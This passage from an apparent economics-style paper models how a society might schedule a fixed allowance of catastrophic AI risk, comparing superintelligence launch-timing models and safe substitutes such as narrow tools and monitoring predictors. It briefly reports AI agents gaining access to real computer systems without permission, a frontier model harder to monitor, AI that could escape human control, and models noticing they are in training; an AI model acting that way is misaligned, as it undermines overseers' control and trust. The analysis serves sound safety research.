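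The forecast matters less when the curvature is near 1, where the plan is the same in every row. It matters again at a curvature of 2, but a longer run of progress is then a reason to spend more of the allowance early.

Once hazard stops falling, the allowance again behaves like an ordinary exhaustible resource. The rest of R covers a fixed number of unit-years of capability, so AI use has to shrink. Under the rule, it falls by ρ/η a year, which is 6 percent when η is 0.5 and 1.5 percent when η is 2. If progress lasts ten years and η is 0.5, capability use grows thirtyfold during the decade and then halves about every twelve years. Di Maria and Valente's condition for lasting consumption fails once g drops below ρ. To keep using AI at a high level, a society would then have to enlarge the allowance or supply the same services with almost no hazard.

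## Deciding how long to delay one large step

A holder cannot spread some uses of the allowance over time. Releasing a far stronger model, for example, is a single step that brings all of its risk at once and benefits that last for years, so the holder can choose only when to release it.

The best time to launch is when another year of safety progress would be worth less than the year of benefits lost by waiting. How far off that is depends largely on how much benefit is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. That amount can be derived from the allowance or from the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. If it is derived from what a catastrophe would destroy, the same forecast of safety progress can justify launching today or waiting for most of a century, depending on whose future counts.

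### The stopping rule under an allowance

Suppose the step brings a benefit of b a year, forever, from the day the holder takes it. The step hazard is h0 today and falls at the exogenous rate g, so taking the step in year t uses up h0 e^(-gt) of the allowance. The step's risk charge, C(t), is this hazard times the price of the allowance in year t, λ e^(ρt), as in the scheduling rule. The charge starts at C0 = λ h0 and shrinks at the rate g - ρ.

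Discounted to today, the net benefit of taking the step in year t is

(b/ρ) e^(-ρt) - C0 e^(-gt).

The first term is the value of all benefits from year t onwards, and the second is the charge. A short further delay loses benefits at the rate b and saves g C(t). The price of the allowance does rise during the delay, but discounting cancels the rise. The holder should therefore wait while

g C(t) > b

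and take the step when the two sides are equal, which happens at

t* = ln(g C0/b) / (g - ρ).

For example, suppose the step would use 0.02 of the allowance today, and each 0.01 used elsewhere could produce as much benefit as the step does in five years. The charge is then ten years' benefit. If g is 20 percent, the first year of waiting saves about two years' benefit and gives up one. With ρ at 3 percent, the best wait is ln(2)/0.17, or about 4.1 years. By then the hazard has fallen by 56 percent and the charge has fallen to five years' benefit.

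The exact date makes only a modest difference. Taking the step immediately or waiting ten years would each lose about 7 percent of the attainable net benefit.

Delaying the step can be best only if g is above ρ. Otherwise the charge never shrinks, so the step is worth taking now if the charge is below b/ρ (33 years' benefit at a 3 percent discount rate) and never worth taking if the charge is higher. If g is above ρ and the hazard keeps falling, even a very dangerous step eventually becomes worth taking.

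Multiplying a large step's hazard by the shadow price of the allowance understates what the holder gives up. The shadow price measures the value of the last unit of allowance, but a step that takes a large share of the allowance also displaces more valuable uses.

The opposite problem arises when nothing else competes for the allowance. The shadow price is then zero once the step fits within R, so the holder should take the step on the first day it fits. With a hazard of 0.25 today, an allowance of 0.10 and g at 20 percent, that is after 4.6 years. However fast the hazard is still falling, the holder has no reason to wait longer, because reducing risk further below a fixed limit has no value under the rule.

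### Binder's rule

Without an allowance, the natural way to weigh the risk of a catastrophe is by the value of what it would destroy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a minimalist model of this kind by Binder (2021). The model compares the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, with the background hazard, which is the risk of extinction from other causes while people wait. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

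Let δ be the yearly background hazard of extinction and s(t) the probability that a system launched in year t is safe. A good outcome requires humanity to survive until the launch and the system to be safe, so its probability is e^(-δt) s(t). Waiting raises this probability as long as the proportional growth rate of s exceeds δ. If another year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 84 percent, a proportional gain of 5 percent, waiting is worthwhile unless the background hazard exceeds about 5 percent a year.

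The assumptions are strong. People can launch whenever they choose, a safe system ends all further danger of extinction, and an unsafe one causes extinction. Nothing else counts, including the length of the wait and the number of people who die of ordinary causes during it.

If launch risk falls at the rate g, the rule also implies that waiting should stop once the risk reaches δ/(g + δ). With g at 10 percent and a background hazard, δ, of 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch once the risk is down to about 1 percent. A background hazard of 1 percent would raise the acceptable risk to about 9 percent. A government that expects its own destruction sooner than humanity's would use a higher δ and launch earlier than the world as a whole should.

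Waiting forever is never best in this model as long as the background hazard stays above some minimum. Permanent delay would then make extinction certain, and any chance of a safe launch is better than that.

### Bostrom's single-launch model

Bostrom asks when to launch if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of people now alive. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can have a risky operation today or wait in the hope of a better surgeon, though the disease may kill at any time.

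Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m0 of 1/40 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch, medicine reduces the death rate to m1 of 1/1,400 a year, roughly that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone. The probability of failure is p0 today and falls to p0 e^(-rt) by year t. Bostrom states safety progress as a yearly percentage and converts it to the continuous rate r, so a fall of 20 percent a year corresponds to an r of 22.3 percent.

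Life expectancy with a launch in year t is

E(t) = (1 - e^(-m0 t))/m0 + e^(-m0 t) (1 - p0 e^(-rt))/m1.

The first part is the years that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the probability of living until the launch, times the probability that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = (1/r) ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 - m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

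The logic resembles the stopping rule, with life expectancy in place of the risk charge. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, waiting at first adds about 62 years of life expectancy per year of delay by lowering the risk (0.223 × 0.2 × 1,400). It also subtracts about 27 years, because 2.5 percent of people die each year and lose their chance at a much longer life. The two effects become equal after 3.2 years, when the risk is 9.8 percent.

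The table shows results for this case and three others, calculated from Bostrom's formulas. The risks and rates are judgments. The second-to-last column includes a 3 percent discount rate. The last column includes that rate and the assumption that a year of life after a successful launch is twice as good as a year before it.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Wait with discounting | Wait with discounting and better life |
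|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | 20% | none | none |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% | 3.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 5.7 years |

The last row shows that even a very dangerous launch can be acceptable under the model. After almost nine years, a fifth of the people alive today have died, and the launch still has nearly a one-in-three chance of killing the rest. Life expectancy is nevertheless 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. In a simpler comparison between launching now and never launching, Bostrom finds that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97 percent.

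Raising the figure of 1,400 years would barely change the best wait. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the wait in the second row would shorten only from 3.2 to 3.1 years. But if life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the best wait would be 8 years.

The constant death rate is more doubtful. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population per year, not the model's 2.5 percent. A constant rate must be 2.5 percent to give an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today will die much later than the next few years. With a death rate of 1 percent, which leaves some room for the present population to age, the wait in the second row rises to about 7 years and the risk at launch falls to 4 percent. Some of the urgency in the basic model therefore comes from assuming a constant death rate for mathematical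 convenience.

The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. At the second row's risk and rate of progress, someone who expects to live another ten years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another sixty should want to wait 4.9 years. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the ill to prefer earlier dates than the young and healthy.

### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

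If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by less than about 9 percent a year, it is best not to wait. At faster rates of decline, the best wait lengthens to a maximum of 3.3 years, when risk falls by about 24 percent a year, and then shortens.

Faster progress lowers the acceptable risk, which is (m0 - m1)/(m0 + r) in the model, but it also brings the risk down to that level sooner. If risk falls by 1 percent a year, any risk below 69 percent justifies an immediate launch, because waiting another year would barely reduce the risk while 2.5 percent of the population died. If risk falls by 90 percent a year, the acceptable level is only 1 percent, but the risk reaches it in 1.3 years. Long waits occur at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to reach the acceptable level soon.

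The stopping rule for the allowance has the same shape, with the best wait first rising and then falling as g increases. If the charge equals ten years' benefit and the discount rate is 3 percent, the holder should not wait at all when g is below 10 percent. The longest wait is 4.2 years, at a g of about 24 percent, and at 90 percent the wait is down to 2.5 years. A short delay can therefore mean that the holder expects AI safety to improve very quickly or hardly at all, and anyone judging a proposed schedule needs to know which.

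When progress is slow, a high initial risk can justify waiting for decades. If the initial risk is 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 35.5 years. For an initial risk of 95 percent, his published table gives 14.3 years, but a reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recomputed the figure as about 31.4, and the formula confirms this correction.

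All these results assume a constant rate of progress. Bostrom also has a model with several phases, in which safety work speeds up once the system exists and later slows.

### What discounting and quality of life change

In the basic model, discounting lengthens the wait. Most of the gain from a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so a 3 percent discount rate shrinks it much more than the value of the next few decades of ordinary life. People then gain less by hurrying but still risk losing nearly as much. Discounting adds little to the wait when progress is fast, but it adds more than six years in the table's last row.

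A better life after the launch instead shortens the best wait, because each year of delay postpones the improvement as well as risking death. Without discounting, this hardly matters, since the extra 1,360 years of life already dominate the calculation. With a 3 percent discount rate, doubling the quality of life cuts the wait in the last row from 15.3 to 5.7 years.

The effect of discounting can reverse if life after the launch is much better. Impatient people then want the improvement sooner, so a higher discount rate shortens the wait. In Bostrom's tables, when quality of life doubles and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait drops from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 5.7 years at 5 percent.

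The acceptable risk cannot exceed (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), however good life after a successful launch would be, because a better future also means a greater loss if the launch fails. With ρ at 3 percent and risk falling by 5 percent a year, this limit is 52 percent, so a good enough future would justify launching immediately even at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less the more of them they have. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With a typical curvature from health economics (0.26, applied to length of life rather than to AI use), the best wait for a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, which is still short compared with a lifetime.

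One forum reader worried that the wait would never end, because anyone who reran the model next year would get the same delay again. That would happen only if safety had not improved. In the table's second row, the risk after one year is 16 percent and the remaining wait is 2.2 years. The people in charge could still postpone the step endlessly. Bostrom points out that they may care far more about today than tomorrow, or that each new group may be young enough to prefer another delay.

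### Counting only existing people

Bostrom's short waits depend mainly on a moral choice that he states at the outset. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive. Under this view, each ordinary death during the delay is a loss of about 1,400 years of life, and the loss of all future generations has no weight.

The effect of this choice is easy to isolate because Bostrom's acceptable risk has almost the same form as Binder's. If m1 is small enough to ignore, Bostrom's acceptable risk is m0/(m0 + r), where m0 is personal mortality. Binder uses the background hazard of extinction instead. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year, which is again a judgment, Binder's rule gives waits of 79, 17, 2.7 and 64 years for the four cases in the table, compared with 0, 3.2, 1.3 and 8.8 years in Bostrom's basic model. The two models nearly agree when safety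 progress is very fast and differ by decades when it is slow.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from an impersonal view that includes possible future generations, even a very long delay can be best if it reduces the risk of extinction. For example, if a good future would last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Binder's waits are much shorter because the background hazard keeps accumulating, not because the lost time matters. In 2026 Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work.

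Critics doubt that the person-affecting view can be separated from what people want. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the calculation ignores much of what existing people value, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka adds that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also complains that the paper states some conclusions, including the claim that surgery is the right analogy, without repeating the moral assumption behind them.

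Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), makes consent the central issue. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Most people would be unable to refuse a launch the way a heart patient can refuse the operation.

Bostrom replied in the forum discussion that he regards the person-affecting view as only one component of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have votes. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on current amenities than on preventing distant harms. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent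 to extinction. Another participant questioned whether people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. That evidence suggests few people are committed to the impersonal view, but it does not show that people would accept Bostrom's risks.

A reader in the same discussion calculated how long people should wait if they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. In the second row of the table, the same test lengthens the wait from 3.2 to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 9.8 to 1.7 percent, and people would still expect to live more than 1,000 years. The method is crude because it fixes the sacrifice in advance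 without weighing it against the value of the extra safety, but it makes the short waits hard to defend to anyone who gives future generations even modest weight.

The same reader raised a different problem, with a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The simple comparison would then favour a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity if it gave the survivors 1,400 years of life. Bostrom answered that the comparison shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that people may object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and may judge deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to proceed.

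Other participants argued that existing people would lose less by waiting if longevity medicine or the preservation of brains after death could save them without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would lengthen the best delay. In the table's second row, halving the death rate before launch lengthens the delay from 3.2 to 6.2 years.

A risk allowance can take precedence over all of these calculations. The 32 percent risk in the table's last row corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.38, nearly four times an allowance of 0.10. A society with that allowance could not take the step for about 32 years, even if it saved the whole allowance for it. That is far longer than the delay the person-affecting model implies and about half as long as Binder's rule would require.

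## What a safe substitute does to the value of the allowance

A society that must wait decades before taking a dangerous step has good reason to look for another way to get the same benefits. It might find a safety backstop, a technology that supplies the same AI services at a higher cost but with almost no catastrophic hazard. No such technology appears to exist yet for general AI services, but the prospect of one already affects how much the allowance is worth and when its holder should spend it.

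A safe substitute that will arrive later weakens the case for saving the allowance, because later users will need the allowance less. A substitute that is already available may strengthen the case, because it gives people AI services while they wait for ordinary AI to become safer. Both results follow from the scheduling rule. The costs and rates in the calculations below are judgments, not estimates.

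### Nordhaus's substitute for oil

The idea comes from energy economics. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, Nordhaus (1973) asked whether markets sensibly priced fuels that would one day run out. The answer depended on what would replace them. He assumed that the economy would eventually run on plentiful nuclear energy from breeder or fusion reactors, which he called the backstop technology.

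In his simplest example, electricity can come from petroleum, which costs nothing to extract but is limited, or from nuclear plants, which are expensive but have unlimited fuel. People use the petroleum first. On the day it runs out, electricity costs as much as nuclear electricity, so the last unit of petroleum is worth that much. A unit today is worth the same amount discounted over the years until the switch. If nuclear electricity costs 10 cents a unit, interest is 5 percent and the petroleum will last 46 years, a unit of petroleum is worth about 1 cent today. If the stock were twice as large, a unit would be worth a tenth of a cent.

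*The Relationship Between Price and Extraction Cost for a Resource* (Heal, 1976) studies a resource that comes in grades. The cost of extraction rises as people use up the better grades, until it reaches the constant cost of a backstop supply, such as minerals from the sea. The scarcity rent in this case behaves very differently from Hotelling's. It is zero when people switch to the backstop, because the last grade costs society as much as the substitute does (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2015, *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*).

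A fixed risk allowance is more like Nordhaus's petroleum. Its units are all alike, so even the last one saves the full extra cost of using the backstop.

### The cap on the allowance's value

Let b now be the extra cost of getting one unit of capability from the backstop instead of from ordinary AI. In year t, one unit of allowance permits 1/h(t) units of ordinary capability. A holder with one unit less could replace that capability with the safe kind for b/h(t). Hence

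value of a unit of allowance in year t ≤ b/h(t).

Suppose that using one unit of capability for a year carries a hazard of 0.02, and that a safe version costs $10 billion more. An allowance of 0.01 then lets us use half a unit of the risky version in place of the safe one, so it is worth at most $5 billion. Once the hazard has fallen to 0.01, the same allowance covers a whole unit and is worth up to $10 billion.

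The cap therefore rises as AI becomes safer, at the rate g if b stays constant. Nordhaus's cap stays fixed because a barrel of oil always produces the same amount of electricity. The allowance may still be worth much less than the cap if people already have most of the capability they want.

A substitute that carries some hazard sets a higher cap on the allowance's value. If its hazard per unit is h_s, each unit replaced saves only h - h_s, and the cap becomes b/(h - h_s). A substitute that removes half of the hazard therefore sets a cap twice as high as a perfectly safe one that costs the same. If ordinary AI becomes as safe as the substitute, the cap disappears, because nobody has a reason to pay extra for the substitute. An imperfect substitute also keeps using up the allowance. At a hazard of 0.001 a year, it would exhaust an allowance of 0.10 in a century.

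### Which to use first

If both kinds of AI are available, the holder should use whichever costs less after adding a charge for ordinary AI's hazard. Under the scheduling rule, that charge is λ h0 e^((ρ-g)t) per unit of capability. When g is below the discount rate ρ, the charge rises over time, so the holder spends the allowance on ordinary AI first and switches to the backstop when the charge reaches b, as in Nordhaus's example. When g is above ρ, the charge falls, so the holder starts with the backstop and switches to ordinary AI later. If the two rates are equal, the order makes no difference.

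This comparison assumes that b is constant. If the backstop becomes cheaper at a rate β, using it first is worthwhile only if g exceeds ρ + β. With a discount rate of 3 percent and a backstop that becomes 10 percent cheaper every year, hazard must fall by more than 13 percent a year.

The allowance can save much more money when hazard falls quickly. Suppose, as Nordhaus did, that people want a fixed amount each year whatever it costs. Suppose also that ρ is 3 percent and that, at today's hazard, supplying this amount with ordinary AI would use up the whole allowance of 0.10 in one year. If g is 2 percent, the allowance covers about one year of ordinary AI, after which people must use the backstop forever. If g is 20 percent, the best plan is to use the backstop for eight years and ordinary AI forever after. By then hazard is so low, and still falling so fast, that all later years together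 use only 0.10. In today's money, the allowance saves about 26 years' worth of the backstop's extra cost, compared with one year's worth when g is 2 percent.

That plan depends on the hazard falling forever. If it falls by 20 percent a year for ten years and then stays constant, the holder should use the backstop for about nine years, ordinary AI for the next seven, and the backstop again from then on. The saving falls from 26 years of extra cost to five. The holder still starts with the backstop, so an expensive safe technology may be the right choice at first even if ordinary AI will later replace it for a while.

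### A backstop that arrives later

In this version of the two-period example, the backstop becomes available only in the second period. As before, the marginal benefit of capability is 100 - x in each period, interest between the periods is 100 percent, and hazard per unit falls from 1 to 0.5. The allowance R is 50.

| Second-period backstop | Risk spending, first and second | Second-period capability, ordinary and safe | Shadow price | Total discounted benefit |
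|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3, 16.7 | 33.3, 0 | 66.7 | 4,167 |
| Costs 60 a unit | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | 60 | 4,200 |
| Costs 40 a unit | 50, 0 | 0, 60 | 50 | 4,650 |

If the backstop costs 60, a unit of allowance is worth at most 60/0.5, or 120, in the second period, which is 60 in first-period money. The holder therefore uses 40 units of capability in the first period, because the fortieth unit brings a benefit of 60. If the backstop costs 40, a saved unit is worth only 40 in first-period money. Even the fiftieth unit of capability brings a benefit of 50 in the first period, so the holder saves nothing.

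A backstop that costs more than 66.7 changes nothing in this example. As the cost falls from 66.7 to 50, each drop of 1 moves one more unit of the allowance into the first period. Below 50, the holder has no allowance left to move, but cheaper safe AI still benefits people in the second period. A backstop costing 60 raises the total benefit by less than 1 percent, and one costing 40 raises it by 12 percent.

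For an ordinary resource, *From Hotelling to Backstop Technology* finds that cutting the substitute's initial cost by a dollar lowers the resource's initial price by less than a dollar. The allowance's shadow price can fall by more. In the example, it falls dollar for dollar with the backstop's cost while the holder is still saving, because the halving of hazard offsets the interest. If hazard fell to a quarter, the shadow price would fall by two dollars for each dollar cut from the backstop's cost.

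The holder spends early because the backstop is unavailable in the first period. If the backstop costing 40 were available in both periods, the holder would have no reason to spend early, because g and ρ are equal in this example. If hazard fell by more than half, the holder would use the allowance in the second period first. A regulator should therefore respond differently to a safe technology that developers can already buy than to one that a laboratory promises for the next decade.

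### The green paradox

Climate economists call a similar effect the green paradox, which Hans-Werner Sinn described in 2008. When oil producers expect cheap renewable energy to lower the value of their reserves soon, they sell sooner. In the simplest model, described by van der Ploeg and Withagen, this expectation lowers the price of oil at every date before the switch to renewables, and people burn the same total amount in fewer years.

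The two economists distinguish a weak form of the paradox, in which emissions speed up, from a strong form, in which the discounted damage from warming also increases. The table's last row shows both forms. All risk spending moves into the first period, where a catastrophe costs twice as much in today's money as an equally bad one a period later. The discounted cost of catastrophe therefore rises by 20 percent, although the allowance is the same size.

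Good news about safe AI could leave society worse off if the holder ignores the harm from a catastrophe and considers only AI's benefits. If the expected harm from catastrophe is more than 58 per unit of allowance spent, on the table's scale, the extra harm from taking the risk earlier outweighs what people gain from the backstop.

Much of the later literature argues that the paradox is weaker than it first appears. *Is there really a green paradox?* (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2012) finds that the prospect of cheaper renewables does raise emissions today if there is no carbon tax. But that prospect also ends the use of fossil fuels sooner, so the effect on warming is unclear and depends largely on whether people eventually burn all the fuel. *Cumulative Carbon Emissions and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2013) finds that a renewables subsidy leaves more fuel in the ground and reduces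 cumulative emissions if extraction becomes more expensive as reserves run down. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) adds that this effect can overturn the paradox. These results come from models, not from measurements of what oil producers did.

The last unit of the allowance is no harder to use than the first, so the allowance lacks the protection that rising extraction costs give oil reserves. The paradox therefore applies more strongly to a holder determined to use the whole allowance than to most oil producers.

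A better backstop can also affect extraction through the interest rate. *General Equilibrium Effects of Green Technological Progress* (Long and Staehler, 2014) uses a model in which producers never exhaust the resource. At a fixed interest rate, a better backstop reduces extraction in both periods. But it also makes people richer, and if they strongly prefer to consume now, the interest rate rises. Leaving the resource in the ground then becomes less attractive, and total extraction may increase. The prospect of safe and abundant AI might similarly raise the discount rate, ρ. If ρ rose from 3 to 8 percent, a holder who expects hazard to fall by 5 percent a year and already has a backstop would do better to spend the allowance first than to keep saving it.

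Private ownership would make the problem worse. If a regulator divided the allowance into permits and gave them to AI developers, the developers would be in the same position as the oil producers. They would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, and a promising announcement from a safety laboratory would give them a reason to use their permits before the permits lost value. One remedy from the climate literature is a carbon tax equal to the damage from each extra ton, which Van der Ploeg and Withagen show prevents both forms of the paradox. However, a tax that rises faster than the interest rate encourages producers to extract sooner. A charge on catastrophic hazard would likewise have to be designed so that it didn't encourage developers to take risks sooner.

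### If the backstop comes late or never

Nordhaus's own backstop was nuclear power, and it shows the danger of counting on a backstop. Verbruggen finds the concept inspiring but calls the choice of nuclear power unfounded and says that it served mainly to complete the model. More than forty years after Nordhaus wrote, van der Ploeg and Withagen still described a world that relied mostly on fossil fuel.

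In the two-period example, a holder who counts on a backstop costing 40 spends the entire allowance in the first period. If the backstop never arrives, the total benefit is 10 percent lower than it could have been, and people in the second period get no AI services. A holder who makes the opposite mistake, expecting no backstop and then getting one, loses only 6.6 percent, and both periods have plenty of AI.

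The holder should therefore plan around the probability that a backstop arrives rather than an arrival date. If the backstop costing 40 has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the holder should spend 40 in the first period, compared with 33.3 if it has no chance and 50 if it is certain to arrive. The holder should save nothing only if the chance is above 83 percent.

Research can change that chance. Van der Meijden and Smulders cite an early model by Kamien and Schwartz in which research spending affects the probability that someone invents a backstop. Similarly, a society can fund research on safe AI while saving its allowance.

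A late backstop could be nearly as harmful as none. The ten-year deadline in the earlier schedule makes sense if a cheap backstop arrives in year ten. With a curvature of 0.5, a g of 20 percent and a ρ of 3 percent, AI use grows thirtyfold by then, and the allowance runs out on the last day. If the backstop were a year late, people would have to give up AI when they were using it most. To cover one more year at that level of use, the holder would have to set aside about 14 percent of the allowance from the start.

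### A limit is not a target

So far, the holder has treated risk within the allowance as free except for the uses it displaces. But a catastrophe is just as bad when the risk of it was within the limit. Let V be the cost of a catastrophe when it happens. The scheduling rule then becomes

U'(x) = h(t) [V + λ e^(ρt)].

The price of a unit of risk is now the expected damage V plus the scarcity value of the allowance, so it can never fall below V. In any year when the backstop's cap on the price, b/h(t), is lower than V, the holder should use only the backstop, however much of the allowance remains.

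The next table adds such a cost to the two-period example. The cost is per unit of allowance spent and is the same in both periods.

| Cost of catastrophe | No backstop: first, second, unspent | Backstop costing 40: first, second, unspent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3, 16.7, 0 | 50, 0, 0 |
| 60 | 23.3, 26.7, 0 | 30, 20, 0 |
| 90 | 10, 27.5, 12.5 | 10, 0, 40 |

At a cost of 60, the backstop still brings some risk spending forward, but much less than before. At 90, the paradox disappears. The backstop leaves first-period spending at 10 and cuts total risk from 37.5 to 10, because ordinary AI in the second period now causes 45 in expected damage, while the safe version costs only 40.

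Van der Ploeg and Withagen reach the same conclusion about oil. In their model, people should stop extracting oil when the cost of the next barrel, including the damage from burning it, equals the cost of renewables. Cheaper renewables therefore leave more oil in the ground. The scarcity rent is zero when extraction stops, as in Heal's model. The allowance likewise has no scarcity value when some of it will stay unspent.

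The floor could be high in practice. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 30 years of world output, and that replacing all risky AI with a safe version would cost 1 percent of world output a year. Risky AI is then worth using only if its total hazard is below about 0.033 percent a year. An allowance of 0.10 spread evenly over ten years would permit about 1 percent a year, which is 30 times as much.

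A holder who aims to use the whole allowance acts as if V were zero, which hardly anyone believes. Even if a society chose a fixed limit because its members could not agree on V, a low estimate that most people accept would be a better guide than zero.

### Narrow tools

The simplest candidates for a backstop are narrow tools, AI systems that each do one kind of task. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 proposal for safer AI, calls relying on such tools an obvious way to reduce the danger, although its authors hope to keep the benefits of general systems. Narrow tools already exist, and one that only reads medical scans has little opportunity to escape human control. Others, such as a tool for designing biological molecules, could still be dangerous if misused.

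Narrow tools can replace general AI in some services and not in others, so the allowance's value has many caps instead of one. The holder should first replace general AI where doing so costs least per unit of hazard avoided. Suppose a narrow tool costs an extra $1 billion a year in one service and avoids 0.001 of hazard, while in another it costs an extra $20 billion a year and avoids 0.002. Avoiding the same amount of hazard costs ten times as much in the second service, so the holder should use the narrow tool in the first and the allowance in the second.

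### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

A proof covers only what its model of the world includes, so the remaining hazard depends on that model. A proof that a power-grid controller never overloads a line does not protect against harm the controller causes through something the model leaves out, such as the behaviour of its operators. Engineers can describe a grid or a chip precisely enough for useful proofs. General services, such as advising a government, would require a model of how people and institutions respond, and nobody seems to know how to build an accurate enough one. This makes the approach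 more plausible as a backstop for well-understood machinery than for most of what people want from general AI, and its extra cost for such machinery is unknown.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI may be the candidate with the most public funding. It is a project of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In September 2026, LawZero announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

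Scientist AI is meant to predict what will happen without wanting anything to happen. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how this might work. The training data would record most text as a claim that somebody made, not as a fact, so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the system predicted that giving it would add too much risk of harm.

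Their main result is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly encourage this. But they have not measured either number for a real system. Each new training run would also carry its own risk. If every dangerous predictor caused a catastrophe, a thousand independent runs at 1 in 10,000 would use up almost all of an allowance of 0.10.

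One objection is that a system that can model the world well will also model itself, and might develop something like goals without being rewarded for them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would still need a rare pattern of coordinated errors to cause great harm. Their reply depends on the assumption that training does not favour this pattern.

The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". For the holder of an allowance, these hazards belong in h_s, the backstop's own hazard, and could make it much larger than the bound suggests.

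The technology is also at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero lists among its research an experiment showing that existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, which bears on whether a model could notice that it is in training. The experiment does not test Scientist AI itself.

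Cost is also uncertain. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says a monitoring system must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors and will need training on the scale of the leading models. Much of that expense is fixed, so the extra cost per unit of capability would be high at first and fall as more people used the system.

A pure predictor would not supply everything people now want from AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding agents with goals. In the short term, he proposes using the predictor to improve the guardrails around companies' existing agents.

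As a monitor, Scientist AI would make ordinary AI less hazardous instead of replacing it, and this could have the opposite effect on the schedule from a full substitute. In the two-period example, the prospect of halved hazard is a reason to save a third of the allowance, but the further prospect of a safe substitute costing 40 removes that reason. A holder who expects LawZero to succeed therefore has to judge whether it will produce a better monitor or a full substitute.

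## Measuring whether hazard per unit of capability is falling

Every schedule so far has assumed a value for g, the yearly fall in hazard per unit of capability. Anyone who sets a real schedule has to estimate g, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Some defences against misuse improved quickly, and newer models misbehaved less often in several tests. But one leading developer found its newest model harder to monitor, and AI agents gained access to real computer systems without permission. None of this evidence is enough to estimate g for catastrophic hazard, so a figure such as 20 percent a year is still a judgment.

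### Fixed capability and the frontier

Greater capability gives a system more ways to cause harm, so hazard per unit can rise from one frontier model to the next even while it falls at every fixed level of capability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, it called the model its best-aligned so far by a wide margin, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model acted harmfully less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did. *Section 4a* summarises part of the model's system card, which describes how Anthropic tested it.

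A simple equation separates the two trends. Suppose that time lowers the logarithm of hazard per unit by g a year, and that each unit of added capability raises it by κ. Then

change in log hazard per unit = -g × years + κ × capability gained.

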